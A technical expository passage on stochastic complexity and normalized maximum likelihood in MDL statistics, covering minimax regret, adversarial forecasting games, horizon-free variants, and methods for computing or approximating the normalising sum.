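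The formula requires COMP and the integral to be finite, and the estimated parameters to stay away from the edge of the allowed range. The class must also behave like an exponential family, at least for large n. Exponential families have a particularly simple form of likelihood and include the coin-tossing, normal and Poisson distributions. Grünwald adds, citing Dean Foster and Robert Stine, that the approximation is generally valid only if there are far fewer parameters than observations. Where these conditions fail, COMP may still be well defined as a sum, but the formula can't be relied on to approximate it.

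### Same number of parameters, different complexity

Many statisticians choose between models using criteria that penalise only the number of parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds one natural-log unit (1.44 bits) per parameter to the code length of the fit, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds ½ log n bits per parameter. BIC includes the part of COMP that grows with n but omits the integral, which depends on the form of the model. This omission can change which model is selected when the sample is small, but it hardly matters for very long sequences.

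Grünwald gives an example from the psychology of perception. In Stevens' model, the perceived strength of a stimulus x is a·x^b, and in Fechner's it is a·ln(x + b). Both models have two parameters and add random noise. Jay Myung, Vijay Balasubramanian and Mark Pitt simulated samples of four observations from Fechner's model and fitted both models to each sample. Stevens' model fitted better in 67% of the trials, although it was the wrong one. Its curves can bend in more ways, so with only four observations they can fit the noise.

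Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, finds a larger effect in two theories of risky choice. In expected utility theory, a person weighs the utility of each payoff by its probability. Cueva's version has two parameters that jointly determine how strongly utility flattens as wealth rises. In the dual theory, utility is proportional to money, but the person distorts the probabilities, with one parameter setting the curvature of the distortion and the other its height. For 50 lotteries with two possible payoffs each, Cueva simulated the sure amounts that a person would consider equal in value to each lottery, with some random noise. Cueva generated 10,000 such data sets from each theory and used each criterion to identify which theory had produced each data set.

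| True theory | AIC | BIC | Cross-validation | MDL with NML | COMP (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 48% | 48% | 68% | 99% | 2.71 |
| Dual theory | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | 7.39 |

With two parameters on each side, AIC and BIC impose equal penalties and so choose the better fit. When expected utility was true, they picked the right theory no more often than a coin toss would. Cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, did only somewhat better. Cueva attributes this to the weakly determined parameters of expected utility, which make its predictions unstable. The two values of COMP (1.88 and 5.12 in Cueva's natural-log units) differ by about 4.7 bits, so MDL chose the dual theory only if it made the data at least 25 times as probable as expected utility did. This requirement reduced accuracy very little when the dual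 theory was true, because expected utility could seldom fit data generated by the dual theory.

The simulations favour all the criteria in one respect, since one of the two candidate models always generated the data. But they do isolate the effect of the models' form, because both models have the same number of parameters. They also show that a model's COMP depends on the experiment, since Cueva computes it for the particular lotteries offered. If the payoffs hardly vary between lotteries, changes in the utility curve make little difference to the predicted answers, and models based on utility curvature become less complex. If the probabilities hardly vary, the same happens to models based on distorted probabilities.

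Cueva also reanalysed an experiment by Mohammed Abdellaoui, Arthur Attema and Han Bleichrodt on choices between earlier and later payments. Two of the candidate theories, hyperbolic discounting and constant sensitivity, have two parameters each. Both can describe people who become less impatient as the payments move further into the future, but constant sensitivity can also describe the opposite pattern. The participants as a group showed decreasing impatience. Constant sensitivity fitted their choices slightly better, and the standard criteria selected it. But its advantage in fit was too small to offset its higher COMP, so MDL selected hyperbolic discounting.

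## What the minimax property guarantees against adversarial data

In the simulations above, one of the candidate models always generated the data. The NML distribution also has a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence, wherever the data come from, even if an opponent chooses the sequence to make the forecasts look as bad as possible.

### Shtarkov's theorem

Suppose a model class has finite COMP for sequences of length n. Then the NML distribution has regret COMP on every such sequence, and any other distribution has regret greater than COMP on at least one. COMP is therefore the minimax regret, and only NML attains it.

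The first half follows from the definition of NML, as noted above. For the second half, let Q be any other distribution. The NML probabilities add up to exactly 1 and those of Q to at most 1. If Q gave every sequence at least as much probability as NML does, the totals would force the two distributions to be identical. So some sequence x has Q(x) < P_NML(x), and the regret of Q on that sequence is

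log(P̂(x)/Q(x)) > log(P̂(x)/P_NML(x)) = COMP.

Barron and colleagues prove this in two lines, without requiring the outcomes to be independent or the class to be smooth, and without referring to a true distribution. If COMP is infinite, however, every distribution has unbounded regret, so there is nothing to optimise.

Two coin tosses are enough to see the theorem at work. By symmetry, 11 behaves like 00, and 10 like 01.

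| Distribution | Regret on 00 (bits) | Regret on 01 (bits) | Average regret if NML generates the data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform code, 1/4 for each sequence | 2 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Mixture with a uniform prior | 1.58 | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| Mixture with Jeffreys' prior | 1.42 | 1 | 1.33 |
| NML | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

The uniform code uses one bit per digit. On 01 it matches the code for the best coin, the fair coin, but on 00 it uses two bits when the code for the best coin uses none. The mixtures shift some probability towards the constant sequences, and NML shifts just enough to make the regrets on 00 and 01 equal. Shifting more would make 01 the worst case.

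The last column concerns an opponent who moves first, by announcing a random source, and lets the forecaster choose the best possible reply. If the source is the NML distribution itself, the average regret of any Q is

COMP + Σ P_NML(x) · log(P_NML(x)/Q(x)).

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if Q is the NML distribution and positive otherwise. The forecaster therefore loses at least COMP on average, even with full knowledge of the source. Giurcăneanu and Rissanen (2006), in *Estimation of AR and ARMA models by stochastic complexity*, list this as one of two properties that justify using NML. Roos (2004), in *MDL Regression and Denoising*, gives the corresponding result for a forecaster who moves first. If the opponent then picks the worst random source instead of the worst sequence, the smallest achievable expected regret is again COMP, so neither player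 gains from moving second.

### An opponent who watches the forecasts

Clarke and Chanda (2025), in *Online Prediction for Streaming Observational Data*, describe the problem as a game between a Forecaster and Nature. In each round, a panel of experts announces predictive distributions, the Forecaster announces one too, and Nature then produces an outcome by any mechanism, random or not. The Forecaster incurs the log loss. The experts correspond to the members of the model class, and none of them is assumed to be right. The expert who does best in hindsight corresponds to the maximum likelihood fit.

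In this game Nature gains no advantage from seeing each forecast before choosing the outcome. NML's forecasts depend only on the earlier outcomes, so an opponent who knows the method could calculate them all before the first round. Whatever Nature chooses, the outcomes form one of the possible sequences of length n. The total log loss is the code length of that sequence, and the theorem covers every sequence.

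An especially hostile opponent always picks the less probable bit, or 0 when the two are equally probable. If the forecaster uses NML for three tosses, the first forecast is 1/2 for each bit, and the opponent picks 0. NML then gives 0 a probability of 31/39 and 1 a probability of 8/39, so the opponent picks 1. After 01 the bits are again equally probable, and the opponent picks 0. The losses are 1, 2.29 and 1 bits, for a total of 4.29. In hindsight, the best coin for 010 has θ = 1/3 and loses 2.75 bits. The regret is 1.53 bits, which is the COMP for three tosses.

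An opponent who can compute a forecaster's forecasts can always pick the less probable bit. The forecaster never assigns that bit a probability above 1/2, so its code length for n rounds is at least n bits, no shorter than writing the digits out. If the forecaster is a computer program, the opponent's sequence also has a short description, consisting of that program, the rule "pick the less probable bit" and the number n. Every computable forecaster therefore fails to predict some long sequences that follow a very simple pattern. Hilary Putnam used an adversary of this kind to argue against the idea of a universal learning machine.

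This also applies to NML. For coin tossing, it assigns a higher probability to whichever digit has been more common so far, and equal probabilities when the counts are equal. The opponent therefore produces 010101… at every horizon. Over 10,000 tosses, NML's loss on this sequence is about 10,007 bits, compared with 10,000 for the fair coin, which is the best coin for this sequence. Relative to Markov chains of order 1, the same sequence has a stochastic complexity of about 13.5 bits, so an opponent of the corresponding NML forecaster would have to choose a different sequence to cause a large loss.

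The minimax guarantee limits how much worse the forecaster does than the best member of the class. The forecaster's loss can still be high, because on some data every member does badly.

### The size of the bound

The regret the theorem allows depends on COMP. For a finite class of |M| members, COMP is at most log |M|, because the normalising sum in Grünwald's formula above is the number of members minus their probabilities of being mistaken for one another. A forecaster can therefore follow 1,000 experts and finish no more than 10 bits behind the best of them, however long the game lasts.

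A class with infinitely many members can also have a small COMP. Tiwari, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*, consider experts who answer each of T yes-or-no questions with complete certainty. A sequence of answers has a maximised likelihood of 1 if some expert gives exactly those answers, and 0 otherwise. The normalising sum is therefore the number of different sequences the experts give, and the minimax regret is the logarithm of that number. This regret is at most d · log(T + 1), where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, the largest number of questions on which its members can produce every possible sequence of answers.

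Threshold rules answer yes for all numbers above c, with one rule for each real number c. No two numbers can receive all four patterns of answers, because the larger gets a yes whenever the smaller does, so the VC dimension d is 1. A list of T different numbers admits only T + 1 patterns, so the regret is exactly log(T + 1), or about 10 bits for 1,000 questions.

The number of distinct experts can also be far smaller than the number of ways to describe them. Tiwari and colleagues start from the marriage network of 15 Renaissance families in Florence, with only the Medici marked. Each of 40 optional rules passes the mark from one family to another connected to it by marriage. The 2^40 possible sets of rules produce only 4,104 different sets of marked families, so a forecaster predicting which families are marked has a minimax regret of 12 bits rather than 40.

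The same work gives an example of what a regret bound does not protect against. It tests a uniform mixture over the possible sets of marked families, which attains the minimax regret once the questions tell all the sets apart, on answers flipped at random with a probability of 5, 10 or 20%. A single false answer reduces the correct set's probability to zero, so the mixture discards it permanently. In every run the forecaster eventually had no candidates left, and its error rate late in the run was between 43 and 47%, hardly better than guessing. This does not contradict the theorem, because the best expert also gave probability zero to some of the answers that occurred and therefore suffered an infinite loss.

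Grünwald and Roos call NML the "most robust" choice for a model class, meaning that it makes no assumption about the source. This differs from resistance to outliers, which is what robustness often means in statistics. For example, the model class might contain normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means in some bounded range. If a hundred measurements are 0 and one is 50, the best-fitting mean is about 0.5, half a standard deviation away from all the ordinary measurements. NML's code length stays within COMP of the best fit's, but the outlier has shifted that fit.

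A minimax forecaster also does not identify a true model. NML for coin tossing has the same regret on 0101… as on equally many tosses of a real coin, so the size of the regret can't be used to judge whether the class suits the data. Comparing code lengths between classes does provide some evidence. Barron and colleagues show that such comparisons eventually select the right class, but their proof assumes that one of the candidate classes contains the source. The case where all the classes are wrong is a separate problem.

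### Whether ordinary data would cost less

One objection to minimax coding is that data rarely come from an adversary, so a code designed for the worst sequence might waste bits on the sequences people actually encounter.

For smooth model classes, guarding against an adversary wastes little code length when the data are not adversarial. Suppose a coin's bias is drawn at random from Jeffreys' prior and the coin is then tossed n times. The best code for this procedure is the mixture with the same prior, and Barron and colleagues show that its average regret approaches COMP as n grows. Random data from a typical member of the class therefore lead to about as much regret as data from an adversary. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, study the cases between these two extremes, where the data come from a source outside the class but are not arbitrary. Under regularity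 conditions, they find that allowing such sources leaves the minimax regret about the same as when the source belongs to the class.

These results concern averages and worst cases, and Barron and colleagues admit to "a nagging suspicion" that some other code might still be shorter for nearly all data. Rissanen had dealt with much of this in 1986, with a lower bound on code lengths that also limits prediction errors. For a smooth class with k parameters, take any code whatsoever and any small positive number ε. If the data come from the member with parameter θ, the code's expected length exceeds that of the code matched to θ by at least

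(k/2 − ε) · log n,

except for values of θ in a set whose volume shrinks to zero as n grows. The comparison here is with the true distribution instead of the maximum likelihood fit, but on average the two differ by only about 0.72 bits per parameter. NML's own excess is (k/2) log n plus terms that do not grow, so no code can do substantially better for most members of the class.

The exceptions are unavoidable, because the code for θ = 1/5 has no excess if θ is 1/5. One can even list every fraction and build a single code whose excess stays bounded for each of them as n grows. But such a list has measure zero in the interval from 0 to 1.

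Barron and colleagues sharpen the result with a short probability argument. If data come from a distribution P, the chance that some other code fixed in advance beats the code of P by c bits or more is at most 2^(−c). This is because the sequences on which the other code wins by that much have at least 2^c times as much total probability under it as under P, and that total cannot exceed 1. If P is the mixture with Jeffreys' prior, so that the coin is drawn from that prior, the chance of a 20-bit win is below one in a million. So for all coins except a set with a prior probability of about one in a thousand, the chance of such a win is at most about one in a thousand. This also applies to NML away from the edges of the parameter range, where the mixture and NML have almost the same code lengths.

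In *Strong optimality of the normalized ML models as universal codes*, Rissanen (2001) combines a worst-case and a typical-case result into a property he calls strong optimality. When the worst possible source generates the data, whether that source is inside or outside the model class, NML comes closest on average to the code length of the maximum likelihood fit. Rissanen then restricts the sources to those he calls the most "benevolent" in the abstract. Giurcăneanu and Rissanen state the corresponding property for sources within their class of time-series models, which is that no code has a shorter mean length than NML, except for parameters in a set whose volume goes to zero.

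### Exceptions worth betting on

A set of vanishing volume may still contain the cases that matter most. Scientists often compare a simple model with a more general one that includes it, and suspect that the simple model is almost right. Parameter values close to the simple model take up little volume in the general class, so the lower bounds do not rule out improvement there.

The switch distribution, which Tim van Erven and colleagues introduced in 2007, makes use of this room. Let P₀ be a distribution for the simple class, such as its NML distribution or a mixture, and P₁ one for the general class. Grünwald and Roos define the switch distribution as

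P_switch(x₁…xₙ) = Σ π(i) · P₀(x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · P₁(xᵢ…xₙ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁),

where i runs from 1 to n and π(i) could be 1/(i(i+1)). Each term describes a forecaster who uses P₀ for the first i − 1 outcomes and P₁ from then on. As with any mixture, the code is never more than −log π(i) bits longer than that of a forecaster who switches at the best moment i.

Suppose the simple class contains only the fair coin and the general class consists of Markov chains of order 6, which have 64 parameters. Suppose also that the data come from such a chain in which every probability is either 0.51 or 0.49. A mixture over the chains must estimate all 64 parameters before it can exploit these small biases. With Jeffreys' prior for each parameter, it falls an average of about 290 bits behind the fair coin over the first 160,000 or so digits, then starts to catch up. A forecaster who uses the fair coin up to that point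 and the mixture afterwards saves those 290 bits, and specifying when to switch takes about 35 bits.

Since π(1) is 1/2, the switch distribution gives every sequence at least half the probability that P₁ does, so its code length is never more than one bit longer than that of P₁. If P₁ is NML, the switch distribution weakens the worst-case guarantee by at most one bit and may save hundreds of bits on some data.

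The saving also affects model selection. For a fixed list of models, AIC tends to select the one that predicts best, but it sometimes picks an unnecessarily large one no matter how much data there is. BIC eventually settles on the smallest true model but predicts slightly worse before it does, and NML behaves like BIC on long sequences. Yuhong Yang proved that no method can fully combine both advantages. Grünwald and Roos report that the switch distribution almost does. With a suitable π, it eventually selects the right model, and its predictions fall short of the best rate by a factor that grows only like log log n.

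The objection is therefore partly right. NML is the right choice for someone who regards all sequences alike, but Shtarkov's theorem does not justify doing so. A luckiness function makes the choice of how to treat sequences explicit. Roos, who called it a slack function, multiplies each maximised likelihood by a weight w(θ̂(x)) that depends on the best-fitting parameter θ̂(x), and then normalises again. The regret on x becomes log C − log w(θ̂(x)), where C is the new normalising sum, so sequences with larger weights have smaller regret.

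With two tosses, a weight of 2 for the fair coin and 1 for each of the two extreme coins reproduces the uniform-prior mixture in the table. Changing the fair coin's weight to 4/3 reproduces the mixture with Jeffreys' prior. The investigator chooses the weights, as with a Bayesian prior, but Grünwald and Roos point out that the weights need not express a belief. An investigator who is sure that a simple model is false may still give it a large weight, hoping that it will predict well enough on a small sample.

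### Playing without knowing the length of the game

A more practical difficulty is that we must know the horizon in advance to use ordinary NML. We saw that it gives the opening 00 a probability of 0.4 when there are two tosses and 0.397 when there are three. After a first 0, the forecast for another 0 is therefore 0.8 in the shorter game and about 0.795 in the longer one. Clarke and Chanda think it reasonable to conjecture that the NML distributions for different lengths do not fit together into a single random process, and these numbers show that they do not for coin tossing.

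Suppose a forecaster has planned for two tosses, but the game continues for a third. The forecaster has given 01 a probability of 0.1, so at least one of 010 and 011 must get 0.05 or less. On that sequence the regret is at least 1.57 bits, compared with 1.53 if the forecaster had planned for three tosses. The difference is tiny, but no choice of third forecast can avoid it. According to Grünwald and Roos, classes for which the NML forecasts do not depend on the horizon exist but are very rare.

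Mixtures avoid the problem, because a mixture with fixed weights is a single random process for sequences of every length. With Jeffreys' prior, the mixture forecasts by adding a half to each count. The regret of this rule approaches COMP as n grows, provided both digits are reasonably common in the sequence. If the sequence is n zeros, the rule gives it a probability of about 1/√(πn), so the regret is about ½ log(πn), whereas COMP is about ½ log(πn/2). This difference of half a bit does not shrink as n grows. At 10,000 tosses, the regret is 7.47 bits and COMP is 6.98 bits.

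The approximation that equates the mixture with NML assumes a best-fitting parameter inside the allowed range, and for a row of zeros it lies on the edge. Barron and colleagues mention modified mixtures that put extra weight near the edges and bring the worst case down to COMP in the limit. One simple version for coins adds slightly less than a half to each count:

α = 1/2 − ln 2/(2 ln n).

At n = 10,000, α is about 0.46. Because α varies with n, the strategy still depends on the horizon, though less strongly. Kazuho Watanabe and Teemu Roos, who proposed this correction, also proved that when outcomes take finitely many values, no strategy that does not depend on the horizon has a worst-case regret that approaches the minimax value.

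An alternative is to normalise one outcome at a time. In *Conditional NML Universal Models*, Rissanen and Roos extend the observed sequence by each possible next outcome, calculate the maximised likelihood of each extended sequence, and divide by their sum. After a single 0, the extensions 00 and 01 have maximised likelihoods of 1 and 1/4, so the forecasts are 4/5 and 1/5. After 00, the forecasts are 27/31 and 4/31. The method does not use the horizon, and each sum has one term per possible next outcome rather than one per possible sequence. Roos and Rissanen (2008) call this approach "sequentially normalized" in *On Sequentially Normalized Maximum Likelihood Models*.

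For coin tossing, its regret is never more than ½ log(n + 1) + 0.72 bits, a bound Rissanen and Roos take from Eiji Takimoto and Manfred Warmuth. At 10,000 tosses the bound is about 7.37 bits, which is between the worst-case regrets of NML and the mixture with Jeffreys' prior.

| Forecaster | Needs the horizon? | Regret on 0000000000 (bits) | Regret on 0101010101 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with a uniform prior | No | 3.46 | 1.44 |
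| Mixture with Jeffreys' prior | No | 2.50 | 2.02 |
| Sequential NML | No | 2.14 | 2.36 |
| NML | Yes | 2.22 | 2.22 |

Sequential NML does better than NML on the constant sequence and worse on the alternating one. Unlike the regret of the other three, its regret also depends on the order of the digits. It is 2.22 bits on 0000011111, although that sequence has the same number of ones as 0101010101.

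Rissanen and Roos argue that differences in regret matter most where the code length itself is small. They compared the same four methods on sequences of 30 digits and found nearly equal code lengths per digit, except where one digit was very rare. Those sequences can be compressed substantially, and sequential NML gave them the shortest codes. The uniform-prior mixture had by far the smallest regret on the other sequences, but they consider this of little importance because those sequences hardly compress. Their argument concerns data compression, whereas a forecaster who is penalised for every lost bit has no reason to count a bit on one sequence as less than a bit on another.

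Forecasting each outcome with the parameter estimated from the previous ones also avoids the need to fix the number of outcomes in advance, but it weakens the guarantee. Grünwald and Roos report that the regret of such a forecaster can grow faster than ½ log n per parameter when the data vary more than the model class implies. No choice of estimator prevents this in general if every forecast must belong to the class. Wojciech Kotłowski and colleagues found that slightly flattening the forecasts does prevent it. For normal distributions, this means forecasting with a variance larger than that of the class by an amount that shrinks like 1/n.

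Some problems involve only one forecast. A learner has a finished set of examples and must predict the next outcome, and the losses on the examples themselves do not count. Yaniv Fogel and Meir Feder developed predictive NML for this case. For every possible next outcome, the learner refits the model as if that outcome had already occurred, and notes the probability that the refitted model gives to it. Dividing these probabilities by their sum gives the forecast. (The formula in Vituri and Feder maximises the probability of the next outcome alone. For independent tosses, this would ignore the examples and always forecast 1/2.)

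After a single 0, refitting with another 0 gives that outcome a probability of 1, and refitting with a 1 gives it a probability of 1/2. Predictive NML divides these probabilities by their sum, 3/2, and so forecasts a 0 with probability 2/3 and a 1 with probability 1/3. Sequential NML forecasts 4/5 and 1/5 because it compares the likelihoods of the entire extended sequences. After n tosses with n₁ ones, predictive NML gives a 1 the probability (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession and also the forecast of the uniform-prior mixture. Its regret relative to the refitted model is the logarithm of the sum, log((n + 2)/(n + 1)), which falls from 0.58 bits after one toss to about 0.014 after a hundred.

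For a single forecast, no other rule has a smaller worst-case regret of this kind. But a forecaster who uses the rule for each of n tosses has a regret of log(n + 1) bits if every toss is a zero. Over 10,000 tosses that is 13.3 bits, almost twice the 7 bits of a forecaster who plans for the whole sequence.

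## When stochastic complexity can be computed

To use any of these guarantees, we need a value for COMP. The other part of the stochastic complexity is the code length under the best fit to the observed data, but COMP involves a sum over the best fits to all possible data sets. This sum may be infinite, finite but uncomputable, or computable but only by a program that takes far too long.

If only finitely many data sets are possible, the sum is finite because no term exceeds 1. A program that can compute each maximised likelihood to any accuracy can then compute COMP to any accuracy and halt, which no program can do for Kolmogorov complexity.

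When there are infinitely many possible data sets, the normalising sum may be finite but uncomputable. Suppose the data consist of one outcome, which is either 0 or a pair (i, t) of positive whole numbers. For each pair, the model class contains a distribution that gives (i, t) probability 2^(−i) if the i-th computer program halts after exactly t steps, and probability zero otherwise. The remaining probability goes to the outcome 0. Every likelihood is computable, because running the i-th program for t steps shows whether it halts at that step. The normalising sum is 1 plus the total of 2^(−i) over all programs that halt, so COMP is at most one bit. But anyone who could compute that total to any desired accuracy could solve the halting problem. Partial sums approach the total from below, but there is no general way to tell how close they are. Approximations to K have the same problem, except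 that they approach it from above.

That class is artificial. For the classes statisticians use, the usual obstacles are running time and infinite sums.

### Counts instead of sequences

A hundred coin tosses have 2^100 possible results, about 1.3 × 10^30. Grouping them by the number of ones, as above, leaves 101 terms. Grouping also reduces the number of terms when there are more than two categories, since the maximised likelihood depends only on how often each category occurs, but it still leaves too many. A hundred throws of a six-sided die have about 97 million possible combinations of counts, and with ten categories there are over four trillion.

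*Efficient Computing of Stochastic Complexity* (2003) showed how to avoid the exponential growth for such data without losing accuracy. The method splits the categories into two groups and combines their normalising sums. Kontkanen's *Computationally Efficient Methods for MDL-Optimal Density Estimation and Data Clustering* (2009) gives its running time as roughly n² · log K steps for n outcomes in K categories. A later version based on the fast Fourier transform needs fewer steps but easily becomes numerically unstable.

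Kontkanen and Petri Myllymäki then found a much simpler method. From here on, let C(K, n) stand for the normalising sum with K categories, not for the number of sequences with given counts. Then

C(K + 2, n) = C(K + 1, n) + (n/K) · C(K, n).

With one category there is only one possible sequence, so C(1, n) = 1, and C(2, n) is the coin-tossing sum. For n = 2 these are 1 and 2.5, and the recurrence gives C(3, 2) = 2.5 + 2 · 1 = 4.5. Direct counting also gives 4.5, because three of the nine sequences repeat a category and have a maximised likelihood of 1, and the other six have a maximised likelihood of 1/4 each. For 100 throws of a die, we start from C(2, 100) = 13.21 and apply the recurrence four times to get about 23,890, so COMP is 14.5 bits.

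The proof uses a generating function, which turns a sum over counts into a power of a series. There are n!/(h₁!…h_K!) sequences with counts h₁, …, h_K, and each has a maximised likelihood of h₁^h₁ · … · h_K^h_K / n^n. Therefore C(K, n) · n^n/n! is the coefficient of z^n in B(z)^K, where

B(z) = 1 + z + (2²/2!) z² + (3³/3!) z³ + …

This series satisfies zB′ = B³ − B². Multiplying both sides by K · B^(K−1) gives

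z(B^K)′ = K · (B^(K+2) − B^(K+1)).

Comparing the coefficients of z^n gives n · C(K, n) = K · (C(K + 2, n) − C(K + 1, n)), which is the recurrence.

The starting value C(2, n) is a sum of n + 1 terms. Mononen and Myllymäki's formula needs fewer, because its terms shrink so quickly that about 700 of them give ten correct digits for 10,000 tosses.

The possible data sets matter as much as the model class. Luosto (2013), in *Normalized Maximum Likelihood Methods for Clustering and Density Estimation*, considers lists of cluster labels. A division into K clusters has no empty clusters, so the sum should include only sequences in which every category occurs. A similar recurrence handles this case:

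C₁(K + 2, n) + 2 · C₁(K + 1, n) = (n/K − 1) · C₁(K, n).

The unrestricted sum increases with every added category, but C₁ peaks near K = n/4 and then falls. If each observation forms its own cluster, only one clustering is possible, and the restricted NML distribution gives it probability 1.

These methods depend on the model class having a simple structure. In a naive Bayes model, several features are independent once we know which group an observation belongs to. Kontkanen's exact algorithm for that class takes time proportional to n², and he had no approximation as accurate as the one for a single variable. Luosto notes that even finding the best fit to one data set is difficult for mixtures of normal distributions.

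### How good the approximations are

The 2003 work also introduced an approximation based on a theorem of Wojciech Szpankowski. It adds two correction terms to Rissanen's expansion, one shrinking like 1/√n and the other like 1/n. Because exact values were now available, Kontkanen and colleagues could measure the error of each approximation directly. These are the values for 100 observations:

| Categories | Exact COMP (bits) | BIC penalty | Rissanen's expansion | Szpankowski's approximation |
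|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.72 | 3.32 | 3.65 | 3.72 |
| 4 | 9.60 | 9.97 | 9.29 | 9.60 |
| 9 | 21.04 | 26.58 | 19.86 | 21.04 |

In Kontkanen's tests with up to 500 observations and ten categories, Szpankowski's approximation was always the most accurate, with an error close to zero even for very small samples. Rissanen's expansion approached the exact value from below, and did so more slowly when there were more categories. BIC soon overestimated COMP as the number of categories grew. With nine categories and ten observations, Rissanen's expansion is 3.6 bits too low, and Szpankowski's approximation is less than 0.1 bits too high. But Szpankowski's approximation applies only to independent draws from a fixed set of categories.

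### Sampling and local normalisation

A more general approach is to estimate the sum from random data sets. In *Monte Carlo Estimation of Minimax Regret*, Roos draws data sets x from a chosen distribution q and averages the ratio P̂(x)/q(x). This average converges to the normalising sum as the number of draws grows.

The choice of q determines how quickly the average ratio converges to the sum. For two coin tosses, uniform sampling gives ratios of 4 for 00 and 11, and 1 for 01 and 10. Sampling from the mixture with Jeffreys' prior gives 8/3 and 2 respectively. The mean ratio is 2.5 under both, but the ratios vary much less under the mixture. The logarithm of the ratio is the regret of q on x, so a distribution with nearly constant regret makes a good sampler. NML itself would give the exact answer in one draw, but calculating its probabilities requires the sum we want to estimate.

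Roos estimated COMP for Markov chains over a four-letter alphabet. For chains of order 5 and sequences of 15,625 letters, 30 estimates, each from a single random sequence, fell between 5,450 and 5,650 bits. The BIC penalty for the same class is about 21,400 bits. Roos considers one sequence accurate enough for choosing the order, because the differences between orders are much larger than the spread of the estimates. However, an estimate from a single sequence tends to be too low, because the average of a logarithm is less than the logarithm of the average.

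Factorised NML instead changes the code to make normalisation easy. Roos, Silander and colleagues developed it for Bayesian networks in *Bayesian Network Structure Learning using Factorized NML Universal Models*. Arrows in a Bayesian network point to each variable from the variables that its probabilities depend on. Exact NML normalises over all possible data tables at once, while factorised NML normalises one column at a time, given the columns with arrows pointing to it. Each of these local sums is a product of multinomial sums, which can be computed with the recurrence.

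The regret, however, is no longer constant. Take a table with two rows and two binary variables, X and Y, and an arrow from X to Y. The local sum for X is 2.5. If both values of X are the same, the two outcomes of Y are fitted together, and the sum for Y is also 2.5. If the values of X differ, the outcomes of Y are fitted separately, and the sum for Y is 2 · 2 = 4. The regret is therefore log 6.25 = 2.64 bits in the first case and log 10 = 3.32 bits in the second. The exact normaliser is 7, so NML has a regret of log 7 = 2.81 bits on every such table. The two codes coincide if the network has no arrows.

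Roos and colleagues generated 1,800 networks and tried to recover their structure from samples of 1,000 rows or more. Recovery was practical only for the smallest networks, which had five variables. Factorised NML outperformed BIC and two versions of a standard Bayesian score on small samples, but all the methods did about equally well on large ones.

### Continuous data

For continuous data, COMP requires an integral over all possible data sets. With 100 measurements of two quantities each, it has 200 dimensions. A widely used shortcut integrates over the parameters instead:

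∫ P̂(x) dx = ∫ g(θ) dθ,

where g(θ) is the probability density of the maximum likelihood estimate at θ when the data come from the member with parameter θ. For n waiting times from an exponential distribution with mean θ, g(θ) is n^n e^(−n) / ((n−1)! · θ). If we allow only data with an average between 1 and 100, ten waiting times give a normaliser of 1.251 · ln 100 = 5.76, and COMP is 2.5 bits.

With discrete data, this shortcut only groups the data sets by their estimate, but with continuous data, the set of all data sets with the same estimate usually has zero volume. For instance, all pairs of measurements with the same average form a line in the plane, and an area integral over a line is zero. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (Suzuki, Fukuzawa and Yamanishi, 2024) supplies the missing proof for the continuous case, using the coarea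 formula from geometric measure theory. The formula measures each such set in its own dimension and corrects for how fast the estimate changes from one set to the next.

The theorem holds if the estimate does not change arbitrarily fast with the data and if, at almost every data point, small changes in the data can move the estimate in every direction. Suzuki and colleagues also point out that changing each density g at a single point leaves all probabilities the same but could alter the integral, because the shortcut evaluates a different density at each θ. They leave open whether every version of g gives the right answer. In practice, different ways of calculating g rarely give different results.

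The condition on small changes fails if we restrict the parameter range. Consider one measurement from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean between 0 and 10. If the measurement is in that range, the best mean is the measurement itself, and these measurements contribute 10/√(2π) = 3.99 to the normaliser. Measurements above 10 all have a best mean of 10 and together contribute 1/2, and measurements below 0, whose best mean is 0, contribute another 1/2. The normaliser is therefore 4.99, but integrating g over the interior of the range gives only 3.99.

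This also affects the extension in *The Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Regular Non-Smooth Models* to estimators with kinks, such as the Lasso, a regression method that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them exactly to zero. The paper's version of the coarea formula is correct, but its proposition that the two integrals are equal is false as stated, because the proposition excludes only exceptional parameter values, and a single exceptional value can be the estimate for a whole region of data.

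A one-parameter Lasso shows this. It moves a measurement towards zero by 1, and returns 0 for anything between −1 and 1. If we allow estimates between −5 and 5, the integral over the data is 3.10 and the integral over the parameter is 2.42. The second integral is 0.68 smaller because it misses the measurements whose estimate is 0. A correct formula would treat each pattern of zero coefficients separately and add the results. The paper also has a theorem about bias from the derivatives that software returns at kinks. That theorem contradicts the paper's own proof that the kinks have no volume, since values on a set without volume cannot change an integral.

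Suzuki and Yamanishi had earlier used Fourier analysis to derive an exact formula for exponential families. It agrees with the shortcut for exponential distributions but is more complicated because it adds an integral over frequencies.

### Why the normaliser can be infinite

If the mean of the normal distribution can be any real number, the normaliser is infinite. For one measurement x, the best-fitting mean is x, so the maximised density is 1/√(2π), about 0.399, for every x, and its integral over the whole line is infinite. With n measurements, each unit of length in the range of possible means adds √(n/2π) to the normaliser, which is still infinite because the range has infinite length. In the counting interpretation, the class contains infinitely many distinguishable distributions.

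Discrete data can lead to the same problem. Luosto's example is the number of trials until the first success, when the chance of success θ is unknown. If the first success comes at trial x, the best fit is θ = 1/x. The maximised likelihood is then close to 1/(e·x) for large x, and the sum of these values over all x diverges very slowly.

Minimising the worst-case regret therefore no longer selects a code. Every remedy requires the investigator to supply something that NML was supposed to make unnecessary. For example, suppose 25 measurements with a known standard deviation of 1 have an average of 0.8, and we must decide whether to fix the mean at zero or use the class that allows other means. The best-fitting mean gives a code 11.5 bits shorter than a mean of zero does, so the decision depends on how many bits we add for the choice of a mean.

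### Limiting the range

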